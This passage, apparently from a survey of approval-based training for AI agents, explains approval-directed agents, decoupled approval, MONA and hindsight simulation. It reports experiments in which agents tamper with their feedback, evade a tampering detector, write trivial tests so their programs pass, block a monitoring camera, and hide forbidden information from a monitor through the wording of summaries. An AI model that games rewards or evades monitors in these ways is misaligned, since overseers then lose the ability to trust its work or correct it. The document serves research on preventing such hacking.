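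Errors that developers invent may be easier to catch than those an agent learns to make in training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it did little better than chance on the programs that had misled their reviewers. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its code. The best source of planted errors is therefore work by the agent itself that reviewers approved and that later turned out to be wrong.

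Developers can plot the approval rate and a measured result on the same chart throughout training. For the shopping assistant, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell below zero. For the models of Wen and colleagues, the chart would have shown approval rising while correctness barely changed. The measured result has to stay out of the reward, or the agent may learn to game it as well. It also has to cover the fault in question. OpenAI was not measuring flattery, so none of its charts could have shown it rising. If approval keeps rising after the measured result has levelled off or begun to fall, the developer can return to the last version saved before the curves separated and change the reward before training further.

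## Approving actions before their results are known

Unlike audits, which use results to find out where approval went wrong, some proposals keep results out of the approval altogether. In foresight approval, the reviewer judges an action by the results it seems likely to have, without seeing the actual results. If later results can't change the judgment, the agent gains nothing by making them look good.

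### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2014, in an essay that also appears as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, and one person can oversee many agents. The predicted rating can also reflect hours of thought about a decision that Arthur has to make in a second.

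A goal-directed agent instead takes whichever action it expects to produce the best outcome by some measure. In chess, it plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best. In the failing-test example, an agent with the goal "no test fails" may delete the test. An approval-directed agent predicts that the reviewer would object, so it leaves the test alone.

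Christiano prefers the second design mainly because its mistakes should be milder. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the problem from them. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does careless work, and somebody notices unless Hugh has approved of concealing it. The design also lets developers decide less in advance. If Hugh approves, Arthur can correct flaws in its own reasoning or even accept a better overseer. Hugh doesn't have to judge the whole future of the world, as someone choosing a goal for a very powerful system might. Developers can start with simple agents and ordinary overseers and improve both together.

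One objection is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano accepts this but argues that the limit is higher than it seems. The Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can have assistants, powerful computers and plenty of time. He can also rate small decisions. A chess program makes many choices about which lines to explore, and if Hugh would judge each one well, the program could play far better than he does. An approval-directed agent could also advise the overseer of its more capable successor. His argument is most convincing for tasks that divide into steps a person can judge separately.

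Another objection is that Arthur may not be able to predict the ratings. Christiano concedes that there is much more data about the results of actions than about what people approve of, but he regards this as an ordinary machine learning problem. Even a weak system could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Christiano expects simple misunderstandings to make an agent useless rather than hostile, and Hugh can always approve of the action "ask Hugh".

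Predicting ratings well might require an agent with goals, since Arthur would choose calculations because they improve the prediction. Christiano replied that Arthur could choose these calculations by approval too. Arthur would then have no reason to search for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of the search. Christiano thought the most important question for further work was whether anyone could realistically build an agent this way. He at first doubted that a search that tests agents only by their behaviour could produce an approval-directed one, but later concluded that it probably could.

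How Hugh rates actions also matters, and a yes-or-no rating can mislead Arthur. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses and accepts a 1% chance of disaster. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, staying put 0.995 and driving onto a collapsing bridge 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has 0.995, so Arthur stays. Hugh could also keep the two-value rating and approve only of actions that were right given what Arthur knew.

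### Whose decision theory the agent follows

Hiding results from the reviewer also changes whose reasoning controls the agent. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) showed this with a puzzle. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the agent to take only that box; otherwise it is empty. The agent may take the opaque box or both.

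Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The boxes' contents are already fixed, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

Suppose the reviewer rates the choice by how much money they expect it to yield. If the reviewer sees only the choice and reasons evidentially, they rate taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. An agent that wants the highest rating then takes one box, even if it reasons causally itself. If the reviewer reasons causally, the agent takes both boxes, whatever its own decision theory. But if the reviewer counts the money before rating the choice, the rating depends only on the money, so the agent has to use its own decision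 theory to work out which choice is likely to bring more.

Oesterheld proved that this pattern holds for all eight combinations of the agent's theory, the reviewer's theory and what the reviewer sees. Someone who wants to leave such questions to the reviewer should therefore collect the rating before the reviewer learns anything new about the world. This makes the ratings less accurate and may slow learning. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation, and it assumes that the reviewer knows everything the agent knows. In most everyday tasks the two theories lead to the same action. They can lead to different actions for software, because many copies of a program may face the same choice, and each copy's decision is evidence about the others'.

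### Asking about a different action

Even a reviewer who judges only actions has to send the judgment to the learning program somehow, and the agent may be able to interfere with it on the way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, call this tampering. If the reviewer answers before the agent acts, the action can't corrupt its own rating, but the agent then has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval achieves much the same without the wait. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the policy π. The agent carries out one of them, a, and the reviewer rates the other, k. The update is

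θ ← θ + α·d·∇ln π(k|s)

where d is the rating as the program receives it. This is COACH's update with the rated action in place of the executed one.

Suppose a coding agent is equally likely to edit the faulty function or to alter the file that stores its ratings, which adds 10 to the next rating recorded. The reviewer rates the edit 1 and, not understanding what the other action does, rates it 0. If the reviewer rates the executed action, the program records 1 for the edit and 10 for the tampering, and the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, the rated action is chosen independently of the executed one, so tampering affects half the ratings of each action. The average recorded rating is (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for the edit and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for the tampering. The extra 10s make individual updates noisier, but the edit still averages 1 point higher, and the reviewer doesn't have to recognise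 the tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the reviewer could be asked about. The extra amount then cancels out of the average update, as constant extra praise does in COACH. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action might improve only its own rating. Suppose altering the file adds 10 only to the rating for altering the file. If the agent is equally likely to tamper or make the edit, tampering gets an average rating of 5 and the edit gets 1, so decoupling fails. If the agent tampers only 1% of the time, the extra 10 appears in 1% of the ratings for tampering, and their average falls to 0.1, below the edit's rating. Decoupling may therefore still work if the agent rarely tampers initially.

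A version based on Q-learning needs a further correction. While its policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so the two become correlated over training. In a small test with two actions, the corrected version preferred the right action for more than 80% of the steps in 98% of runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15% of runs, and a learner without decoupling never did.

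In the main experiment, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D building. Small apples were worth 1 point. A large one, worth 10, was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The feedback reached the learner through the distance between two blocks, so the agent could tamper with it by pushing or throwing them. Another neural network, trained with rewards that no agent could corrupt, supplied the approval and did not penalise tampering.

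| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
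| Reward the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients tampered no more than that. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, from replacing ordinary reward with approval and having the agent maximise only the next rating. Without decoupling, these agents tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples but did not go looking for one.

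The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector, much as the Road Runner agent got past its blocker. The detector had flagged 98% of episodes by an agent it had not been trained on, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, where all the agents trained on approval tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes. The approval in that task came from a network that had learned to avoid tampering. Decoupling therefore seems most useful when the reviewer can't recognise tampering and opportunities for it lie on the agent's normal route. Decoupling also makes the reviewer's job harder, since they must judge an action that nobody carried out.

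### One step at a time

An agent can also corrupt its evaluation through a series of steps that each look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when at least two of the steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return, MONA chooses the action that maximises

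r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the reviewer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but each step has to look useful to the reviewer, because rewards from later steps don't count towards it. A TAMER agent also looks only one step ahead, but not for safety reasons.

The researchers support the method with a theorem about incentives. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training optimises the action for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would increase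 its reward later. It still has an incentive to mislead the person who gives the approval.

The theorem does not rule out hacks that take several steps. An action that looks good for innocent reasons may happen to make a hack possible, and a model may have learned bad behavior before this training began. Farquhar and colleagues argue that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than training that searches for one.

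### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model already programmed well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the program's reward influence how the model wrote its tests.

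The test rating counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose all the tests are correct, and the model's program would pass every test in a trivial set but only 80% of a thorough set. Ignoring the penalties, ordinary training gives the trivial tests a return of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the thorough ones 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. Under MONA, both sets get 0.1, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial ones.

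After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and the agent's program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither agent had written. The difference appeared before the cheating was obvious. In one problem about capitalising the first and last letters of words, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. MONA removed the pressure to write bad tests but gave no credit for thorough ones, so it might have helped less with a model that wrote trivial tests from the start.

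The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The approval was based on how well a policy that did the task as intended would perform from each position.

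An agent that looked one step ahead followed the approval and delivered one box. The further ahead the researchers let the agent plan, the more often it blocked the camera, even though it still received the approval. The agent had to look further ahead to complete the task when the approval contained random errors or when there was no approval. Even with large errors, some planning distance gave good performance without hacking.

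The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network. In the data they released, after ordinary training the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it blocked the camera in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned to block the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. That agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

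In a third experiment, on loan decisions, a model learned under ordinary training, but not under MONA, to get forbidden information past a monitor through the wording of its summaries.

### When results return to the approval

Hacking came back in the loan experiment when the researchers based approval on simulated results. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the researchers used the quality of that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later behaviour, because the copy did not learn, but it learned to phrase its summaries so that the copy would make the rewarded decision.

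Farquhar and colleagues order the ways of forming approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main limit or risk |
|---|---|
| Would the action help the reviewer finish the task personally? | Rules out plans the reviewer could not carry out |
| Does it look useful, given that the agent will continue? | Rules out plans the reviewer can't follow |
| A forecast by experts or a prediction market | Forecasters may foresee a successful trick and rate it highly |
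| The reviewer finishes the task in a simulation, and the score counts | The agent can steer the reviewer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the score counts | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The real result counts | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that the second option will often be the right one, because judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. Their theory suggests that approval need not limit an agent to copying its reviewer. If the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the best next step instead of the expert's usual one. The theorem assumes perfect approval and optimisation.

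In practice, a developer would probably have to train a model to predict approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this in the camera grid. One classifier predicted whether a move belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to hacking, and the difference between their outputs served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails has little chance to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath ran most settings only once, and took the figures for ordinary training and MONA from the original data instead of repeating those runs.

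### The case for letting reviewers see results

The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues support the opposite policy, in which the judge sees a plausible result before giving feedback. They argue that a judgment made at the end of a conversation depends on the customer's forecast of how the purchase will turn out, which the assistant can influence. In their method, hindsight simulation, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A separate language model then reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and a simulated judge compares two such conversations only after seeing the results. The assistant can't improve the result by exaggerating, because the result doesn't depend on what it said about the product.

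The researchers tested the trained assistants with 200 people. The assistant trained on immediate judgments lost more than a point of its rating once buyers learned whether the product was suitable. The assistant trained with hindsight got a similar initial rating but kept it, at 3.71 out of 5, and its regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for the other. Higher ratings at the end of the conversation went with better purchases for the hindsight assistant, but had no significant relationship with purchase quality for the other.

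The benefit of hindsight carried over to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the original model scored 0.44 on average, the one trained on immediate judgments 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight 0.50. Hindsight also helped in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. A language model gave the feedback in training, so these results don't show how well real customers would teach an assistant after seeing simulated outcomes.

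Farquhar and colleagues reply that this method deals with a one-step problem, in which the assistant says something pleasing but false, and that rewarding results invites tricks over several steps. Both sides can be right, because they worry about different errors. Suppose a reviewer scores three possible changes to a program from 0 to 10, either by forecasting their value or by checking the error log a month later:

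| Change | Forecast | Score from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Polished but faulty repair | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| A setting that stops the program recording errors | 2 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, neither training method leads the agent to choose the sound repair. An agent trained on the reviewer's forecasts chooses the faulty repair because the reviewer mistakes its polish for quality, while an agent trained on the error log chooses to stop recording errors. Judging actions before their results are known removes the reward for manipulating those results, but judging them afterward allows the reviewer to correct a mistaken forecast.

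The choice between them should therefore depend on whether the agent can affect the results that the reviewer will see. A shopping assistant can't change a television's resolution, so showing the customer whether it has 8K resolution is safe and informative. The agent in the test-writing experiment wrote the tests that measured its success, so their results are a poor guide. Simulating results doesn't always prevent the agent from affecting them. The shopping assistant couldn't affect the simulated purchase, but the frozen loan decision still depended on the agent's summary.

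### Strategies nobody recognises

Foresight approval can't teach an agent a good strategy that no reviewer recognises as good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players. They realised it was brilliant only after the game. A reviewer rating the move in advance would probably have rejected it, and an agent trained on that rating would have learned not to play it.

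Ordinary reinforcement learning could safely find the move because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Few tasks outside games have a reward that reliable. If a coding agent makes a baffling change and its measured results improve, the change may be brilliant, or it may exploit a fault in the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA gives up such brilliant changes to avoid the exploits. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour. They intended it for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

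Foresight approval also does not prevent deception within a single step. An agent can flatter the reviewer or make a persuasive error, and in the test-writing experiment it could have written a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Letting the agent explain its action before the reviewer decides may improve the reviewer's forecast, but it also gives the agent another chance to persuade the reviewer.

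The designer chooses how much work counts as one step, and an agent can hide more in a larger step. If a step is a whole program, it can contain a trick that would otherwise take many steps, but if it is a single line, the reviewer may be unable to tell what the line is for. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the reviewer can judge accurately, provided that no single step could do unacceptable harm. They warn that steps may have to be short for a very capable agent, though nobody knows how short they would need to be.
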